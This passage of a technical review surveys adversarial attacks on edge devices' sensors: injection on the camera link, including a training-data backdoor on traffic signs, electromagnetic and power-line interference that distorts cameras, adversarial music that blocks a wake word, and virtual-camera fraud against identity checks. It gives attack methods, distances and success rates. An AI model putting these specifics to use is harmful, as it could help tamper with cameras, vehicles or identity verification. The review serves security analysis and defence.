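Some systems split a network between the device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends their output, a list of feature values, to the server, which runs the rest. An attacker who reads out the device gets only the first layers and can't compute the loss, because the final score comes from the layers on the server.

The first layers still give the attacker something to work with. Write them as h, so that the server receives h(x). The attacker can collect labelled images of their own, compute h for each and train a small classifier on the results. This classifier takes the place of the missing layers, and PGD can then run through the whole chain. Alternatively, the attacker can do without labels and look for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from their normal values:

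maximise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

If the attacker averages either objective over many images, the result is a universal perturbation.

The attacker can compute the gradient through the device's layers exactly, or approximately if they are quantised, and has to guess only the rest. The attack should therefore get easier as the device runs more of the network. If the device runs only one or two layers, h represents edges and colours, and changing those a lot need not alter the final label. Once it runs most of the layers, h nearly separates the classes, so the attacker's small classifier has little to learn. The second objective is riskier than the first because the server's layers may not use the features that changed most.

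## Experiments on the path from sensor to processor

Most of the perturbations described so far were changes to stored files. On a working device, an attacker who can't write to the processor's memory has to change the data earlier, either in the sensor's circuits and power supply (entry point B) or on the link to the processor (entry point C). Researchers have tried both on real cameras.

### Why the processor accepts altered data

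Standard CSI-2 carries pixels without encryption or authentication. The checksum in each packet catches accidental errors, but its formula is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who sends false pixels can compute a matching checksum. MIPI's newer security specifications fix this by adding a message authentication code (MAC).

The later stages don't check the image either. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) traced how a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small single-board computer, handles an image. The receiver writes each line of the image into a block of memory. When the end-of-frame signal arrives, the image signal processor (ISP) processes whatever that memory contains. The network then accepts any array of the right size.

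Ideguchi, who analysed image sensors for cars at the Japanese research institute AIST, lists seven threats: altered image data, leaked image data, loss of the image, manipulated light, false I2C commands, false configuration data and counterfeit sensors. An attacker can fit a counterfeit sensor if the computer never checks the sensor's identity. Ideguchi cites earlier work for every threat except counterfeit sensors. He also leaves open whether a security standard for sensors should assume an attacker with physical access. Without that assumption, the standard would not cover most attacks on the link.

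Simpler links don't authenticate the sender either. An I2C receiver acknowledges each byte, but this proves only that something received it. SPI, another common connection between chips, has no built-in error check, and neither do the usual connections for digital microphones, which carry little more than a clock signal and a stream of bits. Some radar chips send their raw samples over CSI-2, so they have the same weakness. A manufacturer can add protection on top of any of these links.

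There is much less experimental evidence for these other links. Ideguchi cites an attack on the I2C clock in mobile robots, and Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which interference altered microphone signals and flipped bits in serial communication. The injection experiments below all used cameras, so they don't show how a keyword spotter or a radar classifier would respond.

Even for cameras, few researchers have studied this stage. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, 14 concern the scene in front of the camera, 15 the sensor and 8 the software that uses the images. Only 5 concern the ISP and related processing, and only one describes an attack on the link. Kühr and colleagues found no paper devoted purely to defending the sensor, and note that defences built into the network mostly do not account for the earlier stages.

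### Signals wired onto the camera link

In *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023) altered image data on its way from a camera module to a Raspberry Pi 4. They wired a device to the link and left the sensor connected. For a brief moment in each frame, the device overpowers the sensor's signal, and the processor receives the device's bits instead. The rest of the time, the device has no effect on the picture.

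The result was a patch of coloured noise in the upper left corner. It covered 80 by 80 pixels of the 1,200 by 1,200 raw image, or 0.4%, and shrank to 8 by 8 pixels before it reached the network. The researchers could choose where the patch appeared but not the value of each pixel, because the device sent a simple repeating pattern that wasn't aligned with the sensor's bits.

A small patch in a corner has little effect on an ordinary network. In a simulation, a normally trained traffic-sign classifier still got 87% of images with the patch right, compared with 96% of images without it. Oyama and colleagues attribute part of that drop to a colour shift in their simulation. Because the patch had so little effect, they used a backdoor, in which an attacker adds patched images with a false label to the training data and the network learns to give that label whenever the patch appears. In this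 experiment, 2,000 of the 39,209 training images carried the patch and the label "speed limit 120 km/h". The researchers assumed that the poisoned network was already in the vehicle.

With the real injection, the network gave this label to 91% of 420 photographed signs of other types. The paper's conclusion gives 92%. Its abstract gives 83%, which the results section reports as the accuracy without an attack, so the abstract probably swaps the two figures.

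A printed version of the mark triggered the backdoor only 11% of the time, because its position in the picture shifted. This comparison favours injection, since the network had learned the mark in one fixed place. An attacker who planned to use a printed mark could train the backdoor with marks in many positions.

It's unclear why the altered lines passed the checksum, since the sensor had computed it from the original pixels and it should no longer have matched. Jiang and colleagues found that their Raspberry Pi discards lines that fail the check, but in the backdoor experiment the altered lines reached memory. Some receivers may keep a damaged line and record an error, and the check then helps only if the software acts on that record.

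The backdoor is the attack's largest requirement, because the attacker must first tamper with the training data or replace the model. Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues removed this requirement in *Adversarial Examples created by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface* (2023). They calculated in advance where patches of noise would make a traffic-sign network give a chosen wrong label to one particular sign. In simulation, they had to alter 5.2–5.5% of the image. They then injected the patches while a Raspberry Pi was photographing that sign, and its network misclassified the sign.

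In images from a moving car, a sign never appears at exactly the predicted position and size, so the team also computed a single perturbation for several versions of the image, much like the universal perturbations for sound. They report a high success rate when the position and size changed slightly.

This second experiment delivered an adversarial example over a real camera link, but not one of the FGSM or PGD type. The patches completely overwrite a few areas instead of changing every value slightly as FGSM does, so epsilon is a poor measure of them, as it is of stickers.

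Both attacks need wires on the link, and in the backdoor experiment the researchers used a laboratory instrument to time the injection. They suggest that an attacker could rent a shared car, attach the device and trigger it later by radio when someone else is driving, but they didn't test this.

### Replacing the sensor's data

An attacker who disconnects the sensor and sends a complete data stream in its place controls every raw pixel and can supply a correct checksum for every line. This is the most precise attack on the link. It can carry an exact FGSM or PGD perturbation, although the ISP and the resizing step still process the image afterwards.

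None of the link experiments delivered an FGSM or PGD image in this way, but other studies cover parts of the attack. Phan and colleagues showed that a perturbation computed for raw data can survive a hardware ISP. Huckelberry and colleagues used boards on which a second microcontroller imitates the camera. These boards have no ISP in between, so the attacker's values would arrive unchanged.

The imitation has to use the sensor's data format and timing. It may also have to respond plausibly to the processor's commands, such as one to lengthen the exposure in poor light. To perturb live pictures, the device must receive each frame from the real sensor, change it and pass it on. At 30 frames per second, it has 33 milliseconds per frame. The PGD run described earlier, with 20 steps from each of 10 starting points, would need 200 gradients in that time. A universal perturbation needs only one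 addition per pixel, so a small device could apply it.

But an attacker with this much control may not need an adversarial perturbation. They can hide an intruder from a person detector by playing back a recording of the empty room. A perturbation has an advantage if a guard watches the video or a company stores it, because the picture still shows the real scene and looks normal.

### Brightening pixels on CCD sensors

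An attacker can inject electromagnetic interference without a wired connection. Circuits and cables act as unintended antennas, so a transmitter close to a camera can add a voltage to the signal inside it. The precision of this attack depends on the type of sensor.

In a CMOS sensor, the type in nearly all consumer devices, each pixel has its own measuring circuit. In a CCD sensor, the charges from all the pixels travel one after another to a single amplifier and converter. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, took advantage of this queue. If the interference changes in step with the readout, each change affects a different pixel. They write the brightness of a pixel as

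Y = α(C_l + C_m)

where C_l is the charge from light, C_m is the charge that the attacker adds and α is the amplifier's gain. C_m can't be negative, so the attacker can brighten a pixel but never darken it.

FGSM requires an attacker to raise some input values and lower others. It shifts the score of the linear person detector from the section on FGSM by 8.7. If half of the weights are negative, an attacker who can only brighten values can shift the score by at most about 4.35, assuming they can target each value exactly.

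Köhler and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't see the camera's output and so can't tell when a frame begins. The injected pattern lands at a random place, may be split between two frames, and has colours the attacker can't choose. From 3 cm away, in a dark box, the team still wrote a conference banner into the picture clearly enough for Google's text recognition to read it.

They also disrupted a barcode reader from the same distance by injecting barely visible random noise. At one camera setting, the software could read the code in only 1% of frames, though other settings were less vulnerable. The reader was conventional software, not a neural network, so the test shows that the picture had lost useful information but is weak evidence about classifiers.

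The low-power transmitter had no substantial effect from more than 50 cm away, though Köhler and colleagues point out that a stronger signal or a better antenna would extend the range. Their attack had no effect on two CMOS cameras. Kühr and colleagues rate electromagnetic interference with CCD sensors as a medium risk for cars, higher than wired injection on the link. They consider its impact severe, but the attack requires experts, purpose-built equipment and a position within a metre.

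*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) summarises two more recent CCD studies. *GhostShot* (2025) lowered two models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false detections, by up to 71%. Its cameras had no housings, which makes it easier for a signal to get in. Liu and colleagues tested MagShadow on five CCD cameras, with success rates of up to 99% against four well-known classifiers and detectors. Few edge devices still use CCD sensors.

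### Coloured bands on CMOS cameras

Jiang and colleagues found a way to interfere with CMOS cameras through the CSI-2 link between the sensor and the processor. CSI-2 sends each signal over a pair of wires and uses the difference between them, which cancels interference that affects both wires equally. But strong interference affects the two wires unequally and corrupts the data.

On the Raspberry Pi, a coloured band then appears in four steps:

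1. A damaged line fails the receiver's error check, and the receiver discards it.
2. The receiver writes the next line in its place, so the rest of the picture moves up by one line.
3. The rows of a Bayer sensor alternate between blue-green and green-red. The ISP doesn't know that a line is missing, so it treats green values as red or blue and the others as green. Green values are usually the highest, so everything below the gap turns purple.
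4. If another line is lost further down, the rows are back in their expected order and the normal colours return.

The error check detects the damage, but the band comes from how the receiver handles the gap. The frame is also a few lines short, so the bottom of the picture may still show lines from the previous frame.

The researchers could choose the position, width and number of the bands by timing the interference. They succeeded on all eight cameras they tried: three development kits, two dashboard cameras, a home security camera, a door-access system and a phone. They didn't open any of the cameras. The maximum attack distance ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 cm with their standard equipment and exceeded 30 cm with a directional antenna.

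To measure the effect, they displayed 100 street scenes on a monitor, photographed them with three of the cameras and ran four object detectors on the pictures. A single band changed the result in 82.7–98.5% of cases, depending on the detector. On average it made an object disappear in 77.2% of cases, created a false one in 60.0% and changed an object's label in 27.8%. In a similar test with two face detectors, the attack succeeded in 76.3% and 80.4% of cases, mostly by hiding faces.

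These rates are high partly because an attack counted as a success if it affected any object in the picture, and a street scene usually contains several. A driver-assistance system would ignore some of these changes, such as a missing parked car in the distance. The researchers also attached a small transmitter to a dashboard camera in a vehicle and used it to hide, create and relabel objects, but again they ran the detector separately on the captured pictures.

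In a few examples, the researchers aimed for a particular result, such as hiding one lorry. They simulated bands on a picture taken in advance, searched for the most effective arrangement, and reproduced it on the camera. The attack worked under ideal conditions, but small colour differences between the simulated and real pictures could change the outcome, and an attacker in the street wouldn't have the picture in advance.

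The rainbow pattern that Zhang and colleagues discovered also affects a CMOS camera, but no lines are lost. They placed an antenna about 5 cm from the cable between a camera module and a Raspberry Pi 4. The pictures showed translucent red, green and blue bands, with the scene still visible behind them. They could make the bands denser or sparser by changing the signal. They think the signal probably acts on the sensor's pixels, but leave the exact mechanism to later work.

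They tested six object detectors on 93 street scenes. The table gives recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds:

| Detector | Without interference | With interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5 (nano) | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv8 (nano) | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv10 (nano) | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| YOLO11 (nano) | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% |

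The four YOLO detectors, which are the smallest versions of their families and the most likely to run on an edge device, lost 16 to 21 percentage points. The two larger detectors lost less than five. Model size may explain the difference, but the designs differ too. Faster R-CNN, one of the larger two, was the most vulnerable of the four detectors in the GlitchHiker tests, so resistance to one kind of band evidently doesn't carry over to another.

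### Face recognition with an unopened phone

Fitzsimmons and Czajka held a wire loop around the front camera of an ordinary Samsung phone, no more than 3 cm away. Interference from the loop produced faint vertical lines that moved across the picture. They showed the camera the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen and ran seven face-recognition models on the recorded clips.

The table shows the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons in which a model fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it would confuse two different people in 0.1% of comparisons.

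| Model | Without interference | With interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| antelopev2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VeriLook | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100.0% |

DINOv3 failed completely, but it is a general image model that few products would use unchanged to recognise faces. VeriLook, a commercial product, failed for about one person in five. For the first three models, the increases in error rate are small compared with their standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. Fitzsimmons and Czajka also count an attack on a person as successful if the error rate rises at all. By this measure, the attack succeeded for 56–58% of people with these three models, which is not far from what chance variation would produce.

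They recommend models trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the representations of different people further apart, because buffalo_l and antelopev2 both use it. GhostFaceNet also uses it but wasn't immune. The researchers attribute this to its small size, 0.82 million weights compared with 25 and 65 million for the other two. If they are right, the protection is weakest in models small enough for cheap devices. However, the three models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't establish that size is the cause.

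The test also differs from unlocking a phone because it compares frames from the same clip with one another, whereas a phone compares a new picture with a stored one taken without interference. An attack that changes every frame in the same way might therefore go unnoticed in this test and still lock out the owner.

Impersonating another person is harder. At a threshold of 0.1%, VGG-Face accepted an altered face as a different person in 14% of cases and VeriLook in 2%, while the other five models never did. VGG-Face's rate rose to 96% at a threshold of 5%, which is far too loose for a lock.

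### Interference through the power supply

*PowerRadio* (2024) describes an attack on cameras through the ground wire of a building's electrical wiring. The attacker injects a signal at one wall socket, for example outdoors, and it reaches a camera plugged in at another socket, even in another room. The signal causes stripes in the picture, which in the home-security example prevented the software from detecting an intruder. This attack has the longest reach of those described here, and the attacker needs neither a view of the camera nor access to it. It depends on shared wiring, so a battery-powered camera should be safe from it.

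*CamPI* (2026) also produces stripes through the power supply, but adapts them to the network under attack. The researchers built a simulation of the stripes and used it to calculate the signal, both with and without full knowledge of the classifier. They tested the attack on seven classifiers in simulation, then injected the calculated signals into a real camera. The attack disrupted classification in both settings.

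The study compared FGSM, PGD and a method based on the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD did better than FGSM, as it usually does on stored images, and the Carlini-Wagner method did best on most of the classifiers. Any change in the predicted label counted as a success, so the comparison doesn't show how often an attacker could obtain a particular label.

### What gradients can add to interference

In *CamPI*, the attacker can't choose pixels, so the gradient has to refer to the signal. If θ is one of the signal's parameters, such as the position of a stripe, and x is the network's input, then

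∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)·(∂xᵢ/∂θ)

The first factor is the usual gradient of the loss. The second describes how the picture changes when the attacker adjusts the signal, and has to come from a simulation. Such simulations are hard to build because, as *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (2024) points out, the result depends on complicated interactions between the waves, the camera's circuits and image formation.

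Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, ran PGD through simulations of this kind to attack software that follows several people through a video. In one simulation, PGD adjusts the positions and widths of coloured stripes. Another imitates the blur that sound causes when it shakes a camera's stabiliser. The trackers carry information about each person from frame to frame, so an error in one frame can affect later ones. Across attacks on pixels and on simulated signals, trackers in the worst cases confused two people more than ten times as often as they did without an attack. The simulations use parameter ranges from earlier hardware tests, but the attacks didn't involve a camera.

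The experiments differ in how much of the picture the attacker controls and in whether anyone optimised the pattern:

| Experiment | Access and distance | What the attacker can set | How the researchers chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oyama and colleagues, backdoor | Wires on the link | Position of a noise patch | To match the backdoor |
| Oyama and colleagues, adversarial examples | Wires on the link | Positions of several noise patches | Calculated for a known sign |
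| Köhler and colleagues | Mostly 3 cm | Brightness pattern, at a random position | A picture or random noise |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.5 to 30 cm | Position, width and number of bands | Varied; a search without gradients in a few cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 5 cm from the cable | Density of translucent bands | By experiment |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Contact to 3 cm | Width and movement of lines | By experiment |
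| *CamPI* | Power supply | Shape of stripes | Optimised, partly with gradients |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Simulation only | Stripes or blur | PGD |

*CamPI* is the clearest case of gradient optimisation combined with injection into a real camera. Oyama and colleagues later also delivered a calculated perturbation to real hardware, but as noise patches.

Optimisation has much less to work with when the attacker controls only stripes. The position and width of ten bands are 20 numbers, compared with the 27,648 values that FGSM can adjust in the person detector's input. Suppose a band covers a third of that input and raises each of its 9,216 values by 0.2, more than six times an epsilon of 8/255. If positive and negative weights are randomly mixed, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by

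√9,216 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2

An exact FGSM perturbation shifts it by 8.7 with much smaller changes. An attacker can search for the position where the band does the most damage, but can't choose the sign of the change to each value.

Real networks respond to edges and colours, so a broad purple band can harm them more than this example suggests. The band degrades the picture much as dirt or glare would, and a person would often notice it. A network's accuracy under FGSM or PGD attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with interference.

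The attacker must also know roughly what the camera will see. *CamPI* and the later study by Oyama and colleagues both calculate a signal for particular images. Jiang and colleagues name three obstacles to doing this outside the laboratory: the attacker has to obtain the camera's pictures, compute the attack in real time and synchronise it with the transmission. A camera fixed on one door makes the first obstacle easier to overcome, since the attacker can photograph the scene beforehand and prepare a signal that works for many variations of it.

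## Tests on complete devices and reports from the field

Most of the experiments described so far ended with the network's output. On a complete device, that output can steer a car or wake a voice assistant, and steering the car changes what its camera records next. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri write that static benchmarks rarely capture such effects.

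### Attacks on a small self-driving car

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked two low-cost research vehicles, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3. Both have an embedded graphics processor. The measurements come from the Yahboom, whose processor is faster.

The software keeps the lower half of each camera frame, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, normalises the colours and passes the result to a ResNet-18 network. The network outputs the point on the road that the car should aim for, and a controller converts this into a steering command. Each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack. The researchers repeated every attack ten times.

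FGSM and PGD altered the image after cropping and normalisation, immediately before the network. This is an attack at entry point D, and the researchers assume that the attacker has already broken into the car's software and knows the whole model. They compared the two methods with these attacks:

- man-in-the-middle: software replaces the camera image or the steering command on its way to the next stage;
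- denial of service: software delays or drops frames;
- phantom: a projector throws false lane markings onto the track.

Steering deviation in the table is the average difference between the command under attack and the mean command in runs without an attack.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time | Loss of frame rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.272 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
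| PGD | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Man-in-the-middle, noisy image | 0.196 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Man-in-the-middle, synthetic image | 0.342 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Man-in-the-middle, steering command | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Denial of service, delay | 0.067 | 1,317% | 75.4% |
| Denial of service, dropped frames | 0.083 | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| Phantom | 0.274 | −6.5% | −4.0% |

Overwriting the steering command had the largest average effect and took almost no computing time. The effect varied so much between runs that its lead over PGD is uncertain, but the result confirms that an attacker who can overwrite the command has little need for a gradient. The projected lane markings moved the steering about as much as FGSM did, and they require no access to the car's software.

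PGD made processing about 35 times slower because the car's processor had to compute each perturbation, even though the researchers applied it only to every third frame. A monitor could easily detect this slowdown, but an attacker could avoid it by computing a universal perturbation in advance.

The perturbations were also larger than those in the usual tests on photographs. The researchers set ε = 1 in normalised units, which is about 57 of 255 brightness levels, or seven times the common limit of 8. For PGD, they took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point. The gradient could therefore move each value by at most 0.1, and the random start accounted for the rest of the change. A log excerpt in the paper lists ε = 0.3 for a PGD run, so the actual setting is unclear. PGD's larger effect than FGSM's may be partly due to the added noise and the slower control loop, although delay alone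 hardly affected the steering.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure the car's path or count lane departures. Once a car has drifted off its line, even a network that isn't under attack would steer differently to bring it back, so some of the steering deviation may be ordinary correction. The experiment shows that gradient perturbations added inside a moving vehicle's software can disturb its steering. They didn't test whether an attacker could introduce the perturbations through the camera.

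### Optimising over many simulated conditions

A perturbation that starts outside the device doesn't arrive as the attacker computed it. Distance shrinks a printed pattern, a slanted view distorts it and sunlight changes its colours. In a room, the microphone picks up the attacker's sound together with its echoes. A camera on a moving device records the pattern from a slightly different position in each frame.

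Even a small shift can stop a fine-grained perturbation from working. Suppose a linear detector's weights alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 along a row of pixels. The FGSM pattern then alternates too, and if it lands one pixel to the side, every change has the wrong sign and the attack helps the detector. If the weights instead change sign only every four pixels, a one-pixel shift leaves three-quarters of the signs correct, and the pattern keeps half of its effect.

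The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, the method that Xing and colleagues used for radar, which maximises the average loss over many simulated conditions. It extends PGD as follows:

1. Draw several conditions at random, such as a viewing angle, a brightness or the dimensions of a room.
2. Apply each one to the perturbed input, using a formula that has a gradient.
3. Run the network on all the results and average the gradients for δ.
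4. Take one step, return δ to the permitted range, and draw new conditions.

In the example with alternating weights, the gradients for the two positions cancel exactly, so the attacker drops the fine pattern. The patterns that still work after the shift tend to be coarse and easier to notice. With N conditions per step, each step also takes about N times as much computation, and the method prepares the attacker only for the simulated conditions.

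### Music that blocks a wake word

In *Adversarial Music* (2019), Li, Qu and colleagues used this method to stop an Amazon Echo from responding to "Alexa". They attacked the wake-word detector because it runs on the device and, by their account, receives far fewer updates than the speech recogniser in Amazon's cloud.

They didn't have Amazon's model, so they built a surrogate from published descriptions of its design. They trained it on public speech collections and on recordings of ten people saying "Alexa". The perturbation came from a synthesiser that imitates a guitar. PGD adjusted the pitch and volume of each note, within the range of a piano keyboard, and left the note lengths fixed. If θ stands for these pitches and volumes, the attacker maximises

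average of L(f(t(x + δ_θ)), y) − λ·M(x, δ_θ)

over many recordings x and simulated room echoes t. The term M penalises music that would stand out to a listener beside the spoken word, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

For the test, a laptop played the music in a home while people spoke the wake word. The Echo's F1 score fell from 92.5% to 11.0%, and the surrogate's fell from 93.4% to 11.0%. The share of spoken wake words that the Echo detected fell from 92% to 10%. This detection rate is the safer figure to rely on, because the reported F1 score implies about eight false alarms for every correct detection, whereas Li and colleagues describe false alarms as relatively uncommon.

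They also varied the volume and position of the music. The table shows how often the Echo responded, averaged over nine positions of the person speaking, with ten attempts at each:

| Volume of the music | Music 1.4 m away | 1.9 m away | 2.3 m away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 dBA | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 60 dBA | 0% | 11% | 19% |
| 50 dBA | 17% | 24% | 28% |
| 40 dBA | 37% | 39% | 43% |

The spoken word averaged 70 dBA, so the music was never louder than the voice. Loudness alone doesn't explain the effect, because the Echo responded at least nine times out of ten in every position when the researchers played random notes, random tunes or real guitar music at 70 dBA from 2.3 metres.

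The Echo never responded when the music started one second before the wake word, and always responded when the music started one second after it. Looping the music meant the attacker did not have to time it, and the Echo then responded in only four of 90 attempts. The music lost its effect when the optimisation left out the simulated room echo.

This is strong evidence that a perturbation computed with PGD on a surrogate can disable a commercial device through the air. It doesn't show whether a current Echo has the same weakness. The attack only blocks the assistant, which is easier than making it carry out a chosen command.

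### A lamp that draws stripes

A similar experiment with cameras used light. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit an object with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see. With a rolling shutter, the flicker appears in the picture as translucent coloured stripes. The brightness of a pixel in row y is

I = I_amb + I_sig·g(y + d)

where I_amb is the picture in ordinary room light and I_sig is what the lamp adds at full power. The function g gives the lamp's average output while that row is collecting light. The attacker doesn't know when the camera will start a frame, so the offset d is random and the stripes can appear higher or lower in the picture. Sayles and colleagues therefore optimised the signal over random offsets, viewpoints and colour errors.

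In one test, researchers used a phone to photograph a coffee mug under a flickering lamp, which produced stripes in the pictures, and passed the pictures to a ResNet-101 classifier. With an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled 84% of them "perfume", the label the researchers had chosen. The rate was 72% at 1/750 of a second, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. The phone reads a new row every 10 microseconds, so each row averages the lamp's output over the time needed to read 50 rows at 1/2000 of a second and 400 rows at 1/250. The longer averaging blurs the stripes.

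The attacker couldn't freely choose the wrong label, because stripes produce some mistakes much more easily than others. Bright room light weakened the attack, and optimising over a wide range of lighting failed to produce a usable signal. The researchers suggest preparing several signals and switching between them as the light changes. They expect the attack to work best in dim rooms, but an automatic camera normally lengthens its exposure in dim light, which works against the attacker. The classifier ran on photographs taken beforehand, so the experiment tested a real camera but not a complete device.

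### Recent tests with speech and drones

Newer audio studies have repeated the over-the-air test with larger networks. For *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played 100 altered utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The speech recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played and recorded the same way. They kept the volume fixed and pointed the phone at the loudspeaker, and they describe the result as an initial validation.

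*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) ran PGD through a neural network that imitates playback and recording. The tests used three types of loudspeaker and three types of recording device, but took place in a soundproof studio, which removes much of the difficulty of an ordinary room. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested sounds meant to protect the user's privacy against Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri running on phones. At 10 centimetres, the assistants still transcribed most of the words in some examples. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports that people can usually hear perturbations that work through the air, which limits their use.

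The most complete recent test of a printed pattern involves drones that follow a person and keep the person's outline the same size in the picture. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking network draw a smaller outline, so the drone flies closer to compensate. The pattern has to keep working as the distance shrinks and the picture changes, so the researchers optimised it for this sequence of pictures.

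Researchers built a drone and attacked it with full knowledge of its tracking network. In flights, they always drew it close enough to capture, crash or attack with short-range methods. In demonstrations, they also captured or crashed three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, whose tracking networks they didn't know.

An attacker can also mislead such a drone with sound instead of a computed pattern. In the experiments for *Banshee* (2026), sound aimed at the camera's stabiliser made trackers switch to another target, including on a closed-source commercial drone.

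### Production cars and decisions over many frames

Combining several frames can make an attack on a device harder or easier. Suppose the device takes a majority vote over five frames and the attack's success in each frame is independent. An attack that works in 90% of frames then succeeds in 99% of votes, but one that works in 40% of frames succeeds in only 32%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sticker attacks on four car models from popular brands. The stickers were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The researchers computed the stickers on two public surrogate models with three methods, then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Of the 30 combinations of sign, method, surrogate and car, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three.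 The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

They suggest that part of the reason is how the cars store signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four models still displayed the sign at the right point, so a single detection had been enough. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack succeeds in 90% of them independently, it hides the sign only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. A false sign needs to fool the car only once, so with an independent 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, it succeeds 88% of the time.

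However, all six attacks on the car without this memory failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars' unknown networks is therefore at least as likely to explain the failures. Either way, a high success rate on separate frames poorly predicts what a car will do. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for the memory, some white-box success rates of roughly 50–90% fell to 6.6% or less.

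### Cases from the field

Evidence that criminals use gradients is much harder to find. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites Apruzzese, who observed that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Intrusion detection software inspects network traffic, so this observation is of little use in judging the threat to cameras or microphones.

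*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE. Some were academic demonstrations with no malicious attacker. None of these works documents a gradient-based perturbation used against a sensor device in the field. They are not a complete search, and incident databases or regulators' files may contain a case they miss.

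Even a thorough search that found no such attacks would be weak evidence that they don't happen. A faint perturbation leaves a picture that looks normal, and the resulting mistake looks like an ordinary error. Many devices don't store their inputs, so an investigator may have nothing to examine. Companies also have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet. But attackers often have simpler methods, which could explain the lack of cases just as well.

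Replacing the camera feed is one such method, and there are documented cases. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in AVID's database of AI failures, describes two people in China who deceived the face check of a local government tax system. Starting in 2018, they fraudulently collected $77 million through invoices from a shell company. Another account, *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system*, explains that they used a virtual camera app to feed generated video to the face-recognition service.

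AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE (2023) calls it an "adversarial attack". Neither label means that anyone computed a perturbation from a gradient, so counting database entries under such headings would be misleading.

In a more recent case from Spain, police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He allegedly changed his face during live video checks, until a software glitch briefly showed his real one. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* reports that he injected the altered video into the camera feed. Cases like this become public partly because attackers make mistakes.

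The tools for this are becoming easier to get. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes software that passes off fake photos and videos as a phone's live camera feed during identity checks. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the security firm iProov got past such checks in a test environment with widely available face-swap and virtual-camera software. A 2024 alert from FinCEN, the US financial-crime agency, lists the use of a third-party webcam plugin during live verification as a warning sign (cited in Haider, *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*).

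A virtual camera on a phone that the attacker controls is much easier to set up than an injection into someone else's device. It could also carry a gradient perturbation, but the fraudsters in these cases did not need one. A fake video shows the network another person's face, which it may recognise correctly, whereas a gradient perturbation makes it misidentify a face that a person would still recognise. Adversarial training addresses only this misidentification, so even a perfectly robust face recogniser would accept a convincing fake video unless something else checked where the video came from.

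## Standards and prototypes for authenticated sensor data

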